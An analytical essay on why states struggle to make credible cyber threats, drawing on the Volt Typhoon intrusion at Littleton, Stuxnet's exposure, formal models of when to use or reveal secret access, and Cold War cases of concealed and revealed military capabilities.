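# Secrecy and signalling in cyber deterrence: why states cannot easily show the intrusions they threaten to use

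## Why a secret intrusion makes a poor threat

Cyber deterrence here means trying to stop another state from doing something by threatening to damage its computer networks or the machinery they control. (The phrase can also refer to threats of any kind against would-be hackers, which is a separate topic.) The main difficulty is that hidden access to a rival's network is useful only while the rival does not know about it. This creates the secrecy-signalling dilemma, in which the target wants proof before it believes a cyber threat, but the proof lets it remove the means of carrying the threat out. Libicki (2009), in *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, already noted that using cyberattacks quickly depletes them.

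### A missile on parade and a foothold in Littleton

On 3 September 2025, China displayed its nuclear missiles at a parade in Beijing marking the eightieth anniversary of the end of the Second World War. China had never before shown land-, sea- and air-launched nuclear weapons in the same parade, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons At China’s 2025 Victory Day Parade*. The announcer told the crowd which formations were nuclear and which were conventional. In the state-run China Daily, Zhao's *PLA reveals nuclear deterrence system* (2025) presented the display as proof that China could retaliate from land, sea and air. *Parading China’s Nuclear Arsenal Out of the Shadows* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, interpreted the parade as a signal meant to keep outsiders from intervening in a war over Taiwan. The federation's analysts concluded from the footage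 that China now seems to have nine versions of its land-based intercontinental missile, but nothing they learned makes those missiles much easier to stop.

On a Friday in November 2023, a man who said he was from the FBI phoned Nick Lawler, general manager of the electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, a town of about 10,000 people. The caller said Chinese hackers were inside the networks of the utility and about 200 other organisations. According to the American Public Power Association, Lawler suspected a scam and believed the caller only after federal agents turned up and the activity logs showed he was right. The hackers belonged to a group that American officials call Volt Typhoon. They had found a weakness in a firewall, for which a contractor had not finished installing the fix. They planted no malicious software. Instead, according to CBS News' *China's capacity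 to hack the U.S. is growing*, they stole login credentials, passed as an employee and then tried to lie dormant. SecurityWeek reported the intrusion under the headline *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*. Tim Haugh, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying service, told CBS that the access had no economic or intelligence value and could only have been for use in a crisis or a war. China denies hacking American infrastructure.

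Investigators left the intruders alone for about another month, to study their methods. Then the utility rebuilt its network from scratch.

The Littleton case shows how a target responds when it learns of an intrusion, although it doesn't test a threat, because nobody had threatened Littleton. Mike Rounds, a US senator, told CBS that China would like to be able to say, in effect, "We know where you're at. Don't mess with us." If Beijing had said that about Littleton, with enough detail for anyone to check, Littleton would probably have rebuilt its network, just as it did without a threat.

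A *foothold* is hidden access to a rival's network that an intruder keeps for later, and *pre-positioning* is gaining footholds in peacetime for use in a crisis or war. Intruders usually get in through a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software, hardware or the way they are set up. An *exploit* is the code or technique that uses the flaw, and a *patch* is the fix. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability unknown to anyone who could fix it. As is common, a patch for the flaw in Littleton's firewall existed but had not been installed, so the flaw was not a zero-day. Neuman and Poznansky (2016), in *Swaggering in Cyberspace*, concede that zero-days get far more attention than their share of attacks deserves, but they expect the same reasoning about exposure to hold for any secret and costly way into a system.

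### What the target has to believe

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening to punish it or make it futile. It is a form of *coercion*, the use of threats or harm to change what another state does. Neuman and Poznansky reduce the target's decision to judging how much damage the sender could do (its capability) and whether the sender would do it (its resolve). If either looks doubtful, the target has little reason to give way.

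A *signal* is an act or statement meant to change one of those judgements. Some signals are *costly*, meaning that a bluffer would be unwilling to send them. Others are *cheap talk*, claims that require no sacrifice to make and that nobody can check. Parades, air shows and missile tests largely establish capability, so the argument in a nuclear crisis is nearly always about resolve. In the Berlin and Cuban crises, each superpower believed the other could destroy it but doubted whether the other would dare to.

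With a cyber threat, the capability is also in doubt. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) note that classic deterrence theory assumes that the defender clearly demonstrates what it can do. They argue that this assumption probably fails for cyber threats, because demonstrating a capability that relies on a zero-day makes it ineffective.

A threat of intrusion is also doubtful for a reason that has less to do with secrecy. A state with a missile can hit anything within its range, but Libicki (2018) argues in *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence* that the ability to attack networks in general does not amount to the ability to attack a particular target, and that even the attacker cannot be sure what it can do until its teams have got inside. President Barack Obama's claim in 2015 that the United States was "still the best at this" was probably believable, but no foreign leader could tell from it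 whether their own power grid was at risk.

Libicki's earlier RAND report, *Brandishing cyberattack capabilities* (2013), considers whether the sender could simply prove that the threat is real. The most obvious demonstration, according to a passage quoted in ClearanceJobs' *Hacking for Changing* (2013), is to break into the enemy's system, leave a calling card, and hope that somebody passes it up to the country's leaders. This creates problems once the leaders hear of it.

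### The cyber commitment problem

The difficulty of using a secret intrusion as a threat is usually called the cyber commitment problem, a name from *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016) by the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay.

Suppose a state has secretly gained access to a rival's power grid and wants to use that access to win a concession. If it says only that it could cause serious damage, the target will tend to treat the claim as a bluff, because a state without access could send the same message. If it names the utility, control system and accounts it has compromised, the target can check the claim. But the target's engineers can use the same details to patch the flaw or reconfigure the network, and the state will lose the access it was threatening to use.

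This is a commitment problem because the sender could safely reveal its intrusion if the target could bind itself to leave the foothold in place after seeing the proof. The two could then bargain over facts they both knew. But no target can make that promise credibly. Gartzke and Lindsay illustrate the problem with Pearl Harbor. War came in 1941 partly because each side had information it could not safely share with the other. Japan did not warn the United States of what it could do, in large part because Washington could not credibly promise to leave its fleet in harbour after hearing the warning.

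Suppose, for illustration, that an attack would cause the target a loss of 100, that conceding would cause a loss of 20, and that the target sees an even chance that a sender able to attack would do so. The target should then concede only if it puts the chance that the sender has working access above 40 per cent. If one in ten states that make such claims has that access, a claim without proof implies an expected loss of 5, and the target ignores it. Proof might raise the chance to 90 per cent and the expected loss to 45, but only until the target's engineers remove the access, when the expected loss drops to almost nothing. Libicki also argues in the 2018 article that, over the long run, a cyber threat can be worth no more than what the target would have to spend to reduce the risk to a tolerable level. If rebuilding the network costs 5, the target will not accept a loss of 20 to avoid the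 attack.

A state loses little by revealing its nuclear weapons, because knowing about them barely helps the defender. Missile defences are imperfect, and one warhead that gets through can destroy a city. The Soviet Union was secretive about nearly everything, yet it drove its missiles through Red Square in front of foreign military attachés and let American satellites watch its bases. Gartzke and Lindsay put nuclear and cyber weapons at opposite extremes in how much disclosure weakens them. Most weapons lie somewhere in between, since an enemy who learns how a tank or a radar works can usually find some way to make it less effective.

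The contrast needs one qualification. Nuclear states hide a good deal as well, above all where their submarines and mobile launchers are. What they can do is show that a missile exists without showing where it will be on the day. For a foothold, proving that it exists usually means giving away where it is. (Gartzke and Lindsay's larger concern is a hidden attack on nuclear command networks, which could leave a state relying on a deterrent that no longer works.)

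They conclude that cyber operations suit "winning" better than "warning", meaning that a state does better to use its access than to threaten with it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) similarly describes cyber conflict as a field in which capabilities are transitory and advantage comes from using them rather than possessing them.

Gartzke and Lindsay do allow exceptions. A general reputation for skill may make rivals more cautious, even a little paranoid, without revealing any particular foothold. The United States probably gained such a reputation when the world learned of Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, and again when Edward Snowden leaked documents from the National Security Agency (NSA). But American officials had wanted neither disclosure and deplored what both gave away, which suggests that they did not think the reputation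 was worth the lost secrecy. Another exception is access that the target cannot remove in time. If an intruder has hidden radio-activated devices in hardware that is hard to reach, its threat could hold for days or weeks after it reveals them. Ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment, also gets around the problem, because the victim pays when the ransom is lower than the cost of reinstalling everything.

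Secrecy may explain less of the weakness of cyber threats than the theory implies. In *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, Booth and Reddie (2026) ran 394 wargames with 1,090 players. Each player chose an action, heard the other players' threats, and could then change course. Threats of cyber punishment changed players' plans less often than nuclear threats did. Booth and Reddie infer that players did not doubt the capability but saw cyber punishment differently. If that is right, a state's cyber threats would still be fairly weak even if it could prove its capability. The inference is open to question, because a player may take on trust a capability that a real government would want to see. Coercion of every kind often fails, so a poor record for cyber threats is not by itself evidence that secrecy is the cause.

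### What discovery takes away and what it leaves

Specialists say access is *burned* when an intruder loses a foothold, exploit or method because someone has used or revealed it. These losses vary widely in size.

The smallest is the implant, the code or stolen account inside the one network. At Littleton, this was the credentials. Dragos (2025), the security company that helped the utility, reports that responders removed the intruder and that the utility then changed the network's architecture to eliminate any advantage the intruder had. The new layout presumably also made some of the data the hackers had collected on the control systems out of date.

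A sender that reveals a software flaw to one rival may also lose its way into many others, because a patch for widely used software goes to every customer. Vice's *It's Time to Stop Comparing Exploits to Physical Weapons* reports that the NSA told Microsoft about the flaws behind a set of exploits, probably stolen from the agency, before a group called the Shadow Brokers published them, and that Microsoft issued a patch. An air force cannot disable a stolen missile this way. Still, a patch protects only those who install it, and the destructive program NotPetya later used the same exploits.

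Discovery can also expose *tradecraft*, the methods an intruder reuses from one target to another. This may be the most damaging loss, and it is the hardest to predict. Neuman and Poznansky warn that several cyber weapons may rely on the same few exploits, so that revealing one weakens the others. They think the danger is smaller when each tool is custom-built for its target. Discovery also makes victims quicker to suspect an attack. Max Smeets, who studies military hacking at ETH Zurich, says in Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons* that Iranian scientists at first blamed Stuxnet's damage on their own mistakes, but would now suspect a cyberattack at once.

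The last thing a state may lose by revealing an intrusion is its relay machines. Intruders seldom connect to a target directly. As *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay 2019) describes, they work through networks of other people's compromised computers, which may be inside the target's network or on the public internet. One set of relays can serve many operations, so investigators who trace a single intrusion back through them may put all those operations at risk. Lindsay lists the wish to keep shared networks usable as one reason states hold back, separate from any fear of retaliation.

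A state whose intrusion is discovered still has the people behind it. They still know how a power grid works, and that knowledge is a large part of the capability, because an attack on physical machinery takes engineers as well as hackers. Smeets describes how Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, improved its methods over time as it learned its way around Ukraine's power grids. A team like that can look for another way in, and how quickly it finds one determines whether discovery disarms the state or only delays it. Stuxnet raises in detail the question of how to value what the state has lost.

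### When the dilemma binds

None of these authors gives a single list of the circumstances in which the dilemma holds. Their arguments imply four conditions, and the arrangement of them here is new:

1. The threat rests on particular access.
2. The target can find and close that access once it has a warning.
3. The target can do so before the sender uses the access.
4. The sender cannot cheaply replace what it loses.

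Where all four hold, showing the foothold destroys the threat. Where one fails, the sender has some room.

A state can threaten retaliation without relying on access to a particular network. The United States typically promises to respond to cyberattacks at a time and place of its own choosing, with whatever instruments suit. Gartzke and Lindsay interpret this threat as drawing its credibility from bombers and sanctions, which still work when an adversary knows about them. However, such a threat leaves unclear what hacking would add to the response.

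Finding and closing an intruder's access takes more than installing a patch. Hall and Rowe write in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* that the target must detect the attack, find the flaw, take the weapon apart to learn how to recognise it, then write and install a fix. An intruder who uses stolen passwords leaves less to detect. Haugh says that getting someone out of a network takes far more effort than keeping them out, and according to Lawler, Littleton did not have the staff to build its new network without federal help. A state making a threat might therefore tell its rival that it has access to the grid without saying where, and count on the search being slow. That would preserve the access, but the threat would again sound like a bluff.

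In *A Matter of Time*, Smeets argues that a cyberweapon's lifespan depends on the attacker and the defender as well as on the type of flaw, access and payload. A repair that takes a month, though quick enough in peacetime, comes too late in a crisis that lasts a week.

The sources disagree about how hard it is to replace a lost capability. Gartzke and Lindsay write of months or years of lost preparation. ALSSA, a US military centre that writes on joint operations, says resources are the biggest obstacle to a cyber capability, which needs continuous funding and specialist staff. But Baiardi and Sammartino, in *Cyber Warfare*, treat the harmful code as one module among several, alongside the means of spreading it and the infrastructure behind it. They argue that an attacker can produce new versions faster than defenders can apply patches, which takes days if not weeks. If this is true of footholds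 in power grids as well as code, a state could show one foothold, lose it, and threaten to use another, as long as the target believed that another existed.

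## Stuxnet: what its discovery cost, and how to value secret access

Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that copies itself between machines. The United States and Israel built it to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, though neither government has officially acknowledged it. It became public in the summer of 2010, and its discovery is probably the fullest public record of what a state loses when others find its secret access. The two states did not use Stuxnet to threaten Iran, since the plan depended on Iran not knowing it was under attack, but a state that reveals its access to make a threat accepts the same kind of loss.

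### The operation at Natanz

The Natanz plant enriched uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at supersonic speed. Iran kept the computers that controlled them disconnected from the internet. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015), a teaching case on the law of war, reprints a New York Times report that traces the operation to 2006. The attackers first got a small program into the plant to map how its computers ran the centrifuges. American officials then borrowed centrifuges that Libya had surrendered in 2003, built what amounted to a replica of the plant across several laboratories, and tested the worm there until centrifuges broke apart.

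According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, a Dutch agent installed Stuxnet in Iran in the autumn of 2007. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) describes an early version that closed valves on a third of the centrifuge groups in one part of the plant. This could damage many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious. A later version changed the centrifuges' speed in short bursts while the control room saw normal readings.

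Iran's centrifuges often broke even without sabotage. Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025), in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, cite estimates that up to 10 per cent would fail in normal use and that perhaps more than 20 per cent failed at Natanz. Iranian officials shut down large blocks of machines and fired scientists. One participant in the Stuxnet operation said the intent was that "the failures should make them feel they were stupid".

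The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, as cited by SecurityWeek, reported that former CIA director Michael Hayden put the cost of developing Stuxnet at $1 billion to $2 billion. Two well-known security researchers doubted the figure. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, concludes that the attackers probably spent far more than Iran did, and that most of the money went to intelligence. Much of what engineers know about running a plant is not stored on any computer, so someone has to gather it in other ways.

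Stuxnet is usually credited with destroying about 1,000 centrifuges, but accounts conflict over when. Anonymous officials told the Times that the losses came within weeks of the worm's escape in 2010, which would mean that the access still worked after the code was public. But Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) found in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Iran had replaced about that number in late 2009 or early 2010. The Christian Science Monitor reported that international inspectors counted 8,692 installed centrifuges in November 2009 and that Iran had disconnected about 1,000 of them by February. The head of Iran's nuclear agency also said in November 2010 that the virus had arrived more than a year earlier. The inspectors' counts are better evidence than the officials' recollections, so most of the damage probably came before the discovery.

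Slayton's analysis estimates that Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme by less than three months. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) puts the delay at about six months, and Dark Reading's *US, Israel Used Dutch Spy to Launch Stuxnet Malware Against Iran*, citing de Volkskrant, puts it at "several years". The lower figures look more plausible. A later assessment by Albright's institute, quoted in Iran Times, found that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion but did not delay the build-up of low-enriched uranium.

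### What the attackers lost in 2010

The worm was supposed to stay inside Natanz. Because of a programming error, it spread to an engineer's computer, and when the engineer later went online it began copying itself around the world. Security specialists in Belarus came across it and traced it to Iran.

Stuxnet used four zero-days. Microsoft (2010) issued an emergency fix for one of them within weeks, added Stuxnet to its removal tool in August, and by September was reporting far fewer infections. Researchers who took the code apart then found the others. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found one flaw that let the worm spread through shared printers and another that gave it greater control of an infected machine. Microsoft fixed the printer flaw on 14 September and had fixed three of the four by mid-October.

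Virus Bulletin's *The ghost of Stuxnet past* (2015) reports that the Equation Group, a hacking team widely linked to the NSA, had used one of Stuxnet's exploits before the worm did. Stuxnet's escape may therefore have put unrelated operations at risk.

Microsoft's first fix was also incomplete. According to a statement by Hewlett-Packard in Computerworld's *Microsoft misses flaw in 2010 patch*, every Windows computer stayed open to the same attack for more than four years. Other people kept using the flaw. Palo Alto Networks (2015) cites Kaspersky's count of 50 million detections on 19 million machines between November 2013 and June 2014. The flaw's survival was little help to the attackers at Natanz, because the discovery had permanently alerted Iran to look for them.

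The exploits were also a small part of the attackers' spending. Axelrod and Iliev mention reports that the most valuable zero-days sold for over $100,000. Even at several times that price, four would total a tiny fraction of a billion dollars. If Slayton is right that intelligence was the main expense, the attackers kept much of what they had paid for, at least until Iran changed its equipment. Their governments also remained willing to continue the sabotage. In 2021 a blackout hit Natanz, and Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* quotes Albright's suspicion that the sudden loss of power wrecked some of the centrifuges.

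Axelrod and Iliev add two consequences that the planners may have underrated because they did not expect the code to escape. Stuxnet broke a precedent against sabotaging industry through computers, which was a loss for a country with as much industry as the United States. It also had the benefit of warning the operators of power and water systems, in America and elsewhere, that such attacks could happen.

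### A reputation nobody had planned

Gartzke and Lindsay argue that Stuxnet's exposure gave the attackers a reputation for skill. That reputation was hard to fake, since a bluffer could not have written the code or broken the centrifuges. The attackers had not sought this reputation, and had even programmed the worm to stop and delete itself in 2012.

It is hard to show that the reputation did much to deter attacks. Soon after the exposure, Iran began a wave of cyberattacks on Saudi Arabia and the United States. One spread to 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, although it did not reach the isolated networks that ran critical equipment. Axelrod and Iliev think Iran acted in haste to show audiences at home and abroad that it was not passive. If they are right, Stuxnet's exposure provoked Iran more than it frightened it. Iran may have held back from something worse, but nobody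 outside its government could know.

Nor did the reputation tell Iran whether American hackers were inside anything other than Natanz, so it could not support a particular threat.

### Use it now or wait

Axelrod, a political scientist, and Iliev offer a way to value access like this. In their model, a state has a single means of access to a rival's computers and chooses each year whether to use it. The state knows how much is at stake this year, but for later years it knows only how likely the various possible stakes are.

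Persistence, P, is the chance that unused access will still work next year. Stealth, S, is the chance that access will still work next year after the state has used it. S is normally lower than P, because using access helps the target find it. Both depend on the target as well as the tool, since a careful target will notice more and patch sooner.

The state picks a threshold, T, and uses the access in any year when the stakes, s, reach it. If w is the discount on next year's gains (0.9 means that a gain next year is worth 90 per cent of the same gain now), the value of the access, V, is:

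V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (E[s | s ≥ T] + wSV) + Pr(s < T) × wPV

The first half covers the years in which the state acts. It collects the average stakes of such years, E[s | s ≥ T], and has a chance S of keeping the access. In the other years it collects nothing and has a chance P of keeping it. Solving for V gives:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × E[s | s ≥ T] / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

Axelrod and Iliev find the best threshold by trying each one. The same answer comes from comparing the two choices in a single year. Acting is worth s + wSV and waiting is worth wPV, so the state should act when

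s ≥ w(P − S)V

The right-hand side is the expected future value that the state gives up by exposing its access.

In one of Axelrod and Iliev's examples, a die roll sets the stakes each year, with w at 0.9 and S at half of P. If P is only 0.1, the state should act on any roll, because the access will probably be gone next year anyway. At 0.8 it should wait for a 3 or better, and at 1.0 for a 4 or better. But with P fixed at 0.8, raising S from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1, because a state that can expect to use its access again has little reason to save it. Rare, very high stakes make waiting more attractive, and Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see in quiet years.

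They apply this model to Stuxnet. Its persistence was probably low because it needed four separate zero-days, and losing one could have disabled it. Its stealth was fairly good, as it avoided detection for 17 months by their count. (Zero Day's figure is three years, presumably because it includes the earlier version.) The stakes were very high, since delaying Iran was worth much more before it could build a bomb than afterwards. The model therefore predicts early use, and the attackers did use Stuxnet early.

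The claim that Stuxnet had low persistence is weakly supported. Elsewhere in the paper, Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that other people rediscovered only about 3 to 5 per cent of browser flaws within three years. At 5 per cent each, four independent flaws would have about an 81 per cent chance of all staying secret for three years. Stuxnet's persistence was lower than that because Iran could have changed its software or equipment, but the paper does not show that it was low. The model's prediction does not depend on low persistence either, because the rule recommends acting at any level of persistence if the stakes are high enough. Stuxnet is therefore consistent with the model but is a weak test of it.

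President Obama's decision after the worm escaped is a better fit. His advisers could not tell him how much Iran had understood, and he ordered the attacks to continue. Once the code was public, leaving the access unused would have done little to preserve it. P had fallen almost to S, so the threshold for acting was close to zero.

### From using access to showing it

Axelrod and Iliev do not apply their formula to threats, but it can be extended to them. The extension and the numbers below are only an illustration. Suppose that showing access exposes it as much as using it would. Then showing it is better than keeping it hidden only if the deterrent gain (whatever the state gains by being believed) exceeds w(P − S)V.

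Suppose w is 0.9 and each year has a 10 per cent chance of a crisis with stakes of 10. In years without a crisis, the stakes are 1.

| Kind of access | P | S | Best use | V | Gain needed to justify showing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting, but lost once shown | 0.9 | 0.1 | Wait for a crisis | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Short-lived | 0.5 | 0.1 | Use at once | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| Lasting and easily regained | 0.9 | 0.5 | Wait for a crisis | 4.4 | 1.6 |

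A state loses the most by revealing access that would last if kept secret but that the target could easily remove once it knew. A state that could quickly get back in would lose much less, even though its access is worth more.

The figure of 0.75, the smallest loss of the three, understates what a state gives up by showing short-lived access. It compares showing the access with keeping it, but a state would use access this fragile at once, for a gain of at least 1. A threat is therefore the better choice only if it gains more than 1. In a crisis, an attack yields 10 with any of the three kinds of access, so a threat has to gain more than 10. This is another form of Gartzke and Lindsay's point about winning and warning, although a threat may still be preferable if an attack would bring retaliation, which the stakes of 10 do not include.

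The calculation's largest omission is what the target believes. It treats the deterrent gain as a fixed number, but a target that has just seen the access will ask whether it still works. Suppose that a fully believed threat would be worth 10 to the sender, and that the target discounts it by the chance that the access has survived. With S at 0.1, the threat is worth about 1, well short of the 2.7 needed. With S at 0.5, it is worth about 5, above the 1.6 needed. Low stealth therefore raises the gain a state needs to justify showing its access and reduces the gain it gets.

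That calculation uses the chance of survival over a whole year. If a crisis ends before the target can finish its repairs, the deterrent gain could be close to the full 10, while the threshold would still be 2.7.

The model also leaves out a state's other footholds, and it treats the stakes as a matter of chance, although a threat might itself start a crisis. Axelrod and Iliev say the model needs to be extended to cover two sides that can each attack, learn and deter.

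Axelrod and Iliev's closest example to a threat involves no hacking. In September 2010, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, and China stopped exporting rare earths, which are minerals used in electronics and cars. China controlled 97 per cent of world exports. Japan released the captain within three days, and it and other importers then began investing in supplies from elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev argue that China wasted a lever of high persistence and low stealth on a minor dispute. That judgement looks weaker now, because China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, in a trade dispute with the United States, and importers still had no adequate substitute. They had known about the weakness but had not spent enough to remove it. The lever's stealth, in the model's sense, was therefore much higher than it seemed in 2014.

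### Sabotage that depends on doubt

For a time, Stuxnet also led Iranians to blame themselves, a benefit that the timing model doesn't include. Vićić and colleagues build a separate model around this effect. They find that an attack the target never notices can still help to coerce it if an open measure, such as sanctions, makes the project costly to continue.

In the model a government is pursuing a project, such as a bomb, while a rival threatens sanctions if it goes on. The government does not know its chance of success, b, and judges it from test results. A hidden attack makes those results look worse by dividing them by 1 + γ. The government knows that this could be happening. Let q be the probability it gives to facing a rival that is able to attack and does so. (The paper works with p, the probability of a rival that cannot, so q is 1 − p.) When an attack does take place, the government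 abandons the project if

b < (cost of sanctions / value of success) ÷ [q + (1 − q)/(1 + γ)]

Suppose sanctions would cost 30, success is worth 100, and an attack halves the apparent results. If sabotage is impossible, the government gives up when its chance of success is below 30 per cent. If it thinks sabotage is only 10 per cent likely, a hidden attack makes it abandon projects whose true chance of success is as high as about 55 per cent. That cutoff falls to 40 per cent if it thinks sabotage is 50 per cent likely, and to about 32 per cent if it thinks sabotage is 90 per cent likely. If it is certain of sabotage, the cutoff returns to 30 per cent because it corrects for the attack.

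By then the attacks achieve nothing, but the rival cannot safely stop, because the government would go on correcting for sabotage that was no longer happening and would overestimate how well its project was doing. Vićić and colleagues show that a state with this capability can end up worse off than if it could prove it had none. A state that has the reputation but not the capability does worse still. In the example, if the government's suspicion is 50 per cent and there is no attack, it gives up only when its chance of success is below 20 per cent. The reputation that might help a state to deter therefore works against it when it wants to sabotage in secret.

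The formula probably overstates the benefit a little, because it keeps the government's suspicion of sabotage the same however bad the results are. Surprisingly bad results should increase that suspicion. If every chance of success was equally likely to begin with, accounting for this would lower the cutoff from 55 per cent to about 51 per cent.

The tool Fast16 comes closer to the model than Stuxnet, because it broke no machinery. SecurityWeek reported in 2026 that the security company SentinelOne had found it and thought the United States might have developed it. According to Zero Day, researchers at another company, Symantec, then worked out that the code dates from 2005 and altered the results of computer simulations of nuclear explosions so that a working design would appear to fail. Albright thinks the target was almost certainly Iran. The tool's developers added support for many versions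 of the simulation software out of order, and the researchers suspect that the targeted engineers kept switching versions in the hope of better results. Nobody has shown how much time the engineers lost.

The evidence from after 2010 fits the prediction that suspicion weakens sabotage. When a fire broke out at Natanz in 2020, Iran immediately accused Israel, whose defence minister replied that not every event in Iran was necessarily related to Israel. After the 2021 blackout, Iran's foreign minister promised more advanced centrifuges and said the attack would strengthen Iran's position in the nuclear talks then under way. Kim Jong-un reportedly responded to a run of failed North Korean missile tests by ordering an investigation into American sabotage. He also publicly honoured his rocket scientists, whereas Iran had fired its engineers. Whether the United States was sabotaging those tests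 is still disputed.

Vićić and colleagues suggest, less convincingly, that Stuxnet helped bring Iran to the negotiations that produced the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran did become more willing to talk in those years, but sanctions were also tightening, and they accept that nobody can know what would have happened without the worm. They also contrast Stuxnet with the American and Israeli air strikes of June 2025, which did far more damage but seemed to leave Iran no more willing to negotiate. The strikes did, however, stop enrichment at the sites they hit. According to an analysis of satellite images from the 2026 war, reported by The Jerusalem Post, those facilities had already been destroyed and suffered little new damage.

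Zero Day argues that exposure kept hurting Iran in a different way. Engineers who suspect sabotage trust their computers less, and the model does not count the time they spend checking them. If they spend a lot of time on this, a capability keeps some value after it is exposed. But that value has little use in coercion, because the United States could not offer to remove the suspicion in return for a concession.

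## Cold War submarine tracking, stealth and jamming: when states revealed secret weapons

States faced this dilemma long before they could hack one another. In the 1960s the United States Navy learned to find and follow the Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. American leaders hid this from Moscow because they feared the Soviet navy would respond with quieter submarines. By the 1980s, American admirals were describing much the same ability in public testimony to Congress. In *Conceal or Reveal*, the political scientists Green and Long (2020) try to explain why a state would hide an advantage in one decade and advertise it in another.

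### Substitutes and countermeasures

A *clandestine capability* is a military capability that works only while the rival does not know that it exists or how it works. For example, a way of jamming a radio network may be worthless once the rival knows to change the network. Most earlier scholars thought states had little reason to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long think this is often true, but depends on two variables.

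One factor is uniqueness, meaning whether the state has another way to do the same job. A state with several ways to locate enemy submarines can still find them if it loses one. The other is the rival's responsiveness, or how quickly and cheaply it could fix the weakness once it knew. A state is most likely to reveal a capability when it has substitutes and expects the rival to struggle to counter it. Long, by then working for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, says in International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021) that a state can reveal such a capability "all day long". A capability that is unique and easy to counter should stay secret. The theory is unclear about capabilities that are unique but hard to counter, or replaceable but easy to counter.

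These variables correspond roughly to parts of Axelrod and Iliev's timing model. A capability has high stealth against a slow rival because it is likely to survive being shown. Their model leaves out substitutes, which reduce what the state loses if the capability does not survive.

The value of revealing a capability also depends on timing. In a major war, a state will use what it has. In a crisis, it might reveal a capability to prevent a war, but Long warns that the rival can back down, repair the weakness and reopen the dispute two years later. The state would then have lost the capability and only delayed the dispute. He sees more to gain in a long peacetime rivalry, where revealing a capability can influence what weapons the rival builds and how it spends its money.

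### How the submarine secret got out

Both variables favoured secrecy in the 1960s. American officials believed that tracking the submarines would give them very good warning if Moscow was preparing for a major war, and they had few other sources of warning. They also thought the Soviets could fix the weakness fairly easily.

The secret got out anyway when John Walker, an American sailor who spied for the Soviet Union, and his accomplices in the navy told Moscow how exposed its submarines were. The American public did not know, and Washington took a while to work out what had happened. Soviet missile submarines had been patrolling fairly close to the American coast. The Soviet Union then built missiles with a much longer range, so that the submarines could stay near home, protected by its own ships and aircraft. According to Long, this was hugely expensive and involved some odd interim designs.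 The United States needed years to recover part of the advantage it had lost.

Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, says that longer-range missiles let the Soviet navy act on an old preference for defence, and that Western tracking was improving in any case. If so, Walker's spying may only have hastened a shift to defence that was already likely.

By the 1980s, American officials were confident that Soviet industry could not build truly quiet submarines, even if the Soviets knew a good deal about how the United States found them. One former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets "the mountain" of American military industry and convince them it was too high to climb. Long judges this campaign fairly effective.

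The submarine case is good evidence that officials considered countermeasures before they spoke. It is weaker evidence about the role of substitutes, because Long attributes the new openness to the Soviets' difficulty in responding, not to a new American alternative to tracking. The Soviets had also known since Walker's spying that they had a problem, so the admirals had less left to reveal. It is harder to establish whether the admirals' testimony changed Soviet spending than why they gave it.

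### Jamming, intercepts and stealth

Green and Long apply the same reasoning to three shorter cases in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017). CANOPY WING was an alleged American programme of the early 1980s for disrupting Soviet military command, including command of nuclear forces. The evidence comes from East German intelligence files, which Gartzke and Lindsay quote as describing blocking communications just before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines. They reason that the United States could have used it only once, because a blinded opponent would recover, expect an attack and rebuild its networks, making much of the American preparation useless.

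Green and Long think Washington kept quiet about CANOPY WING because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. A spy seems to have told them about it anyway. Lindsay (2020), in *Digital Strangelove*, writes that the Soviets learned of the programme from a source inside NATO and changed their communications protocols. Green and Long say only that the Soviets may have changed the protocols for their nuclear forces. Their more cautious account is safer because little evidence is public.

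The Reagan administration made the opposite choice in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, Korean Air Lines Flight 007. It released American intercepts of Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about what had happened. Green and Long suggest a possible explanation, which is that the ability to pick up these low-level voice transmissions was useful but hardly unique, and that new procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviets and likely to meet resistance from their air defence forces, a powerful bureaucracy. The gain was also unusually safe, because Moscow could not undo the embarrassment by changing its radios once the world had heard the recordings.

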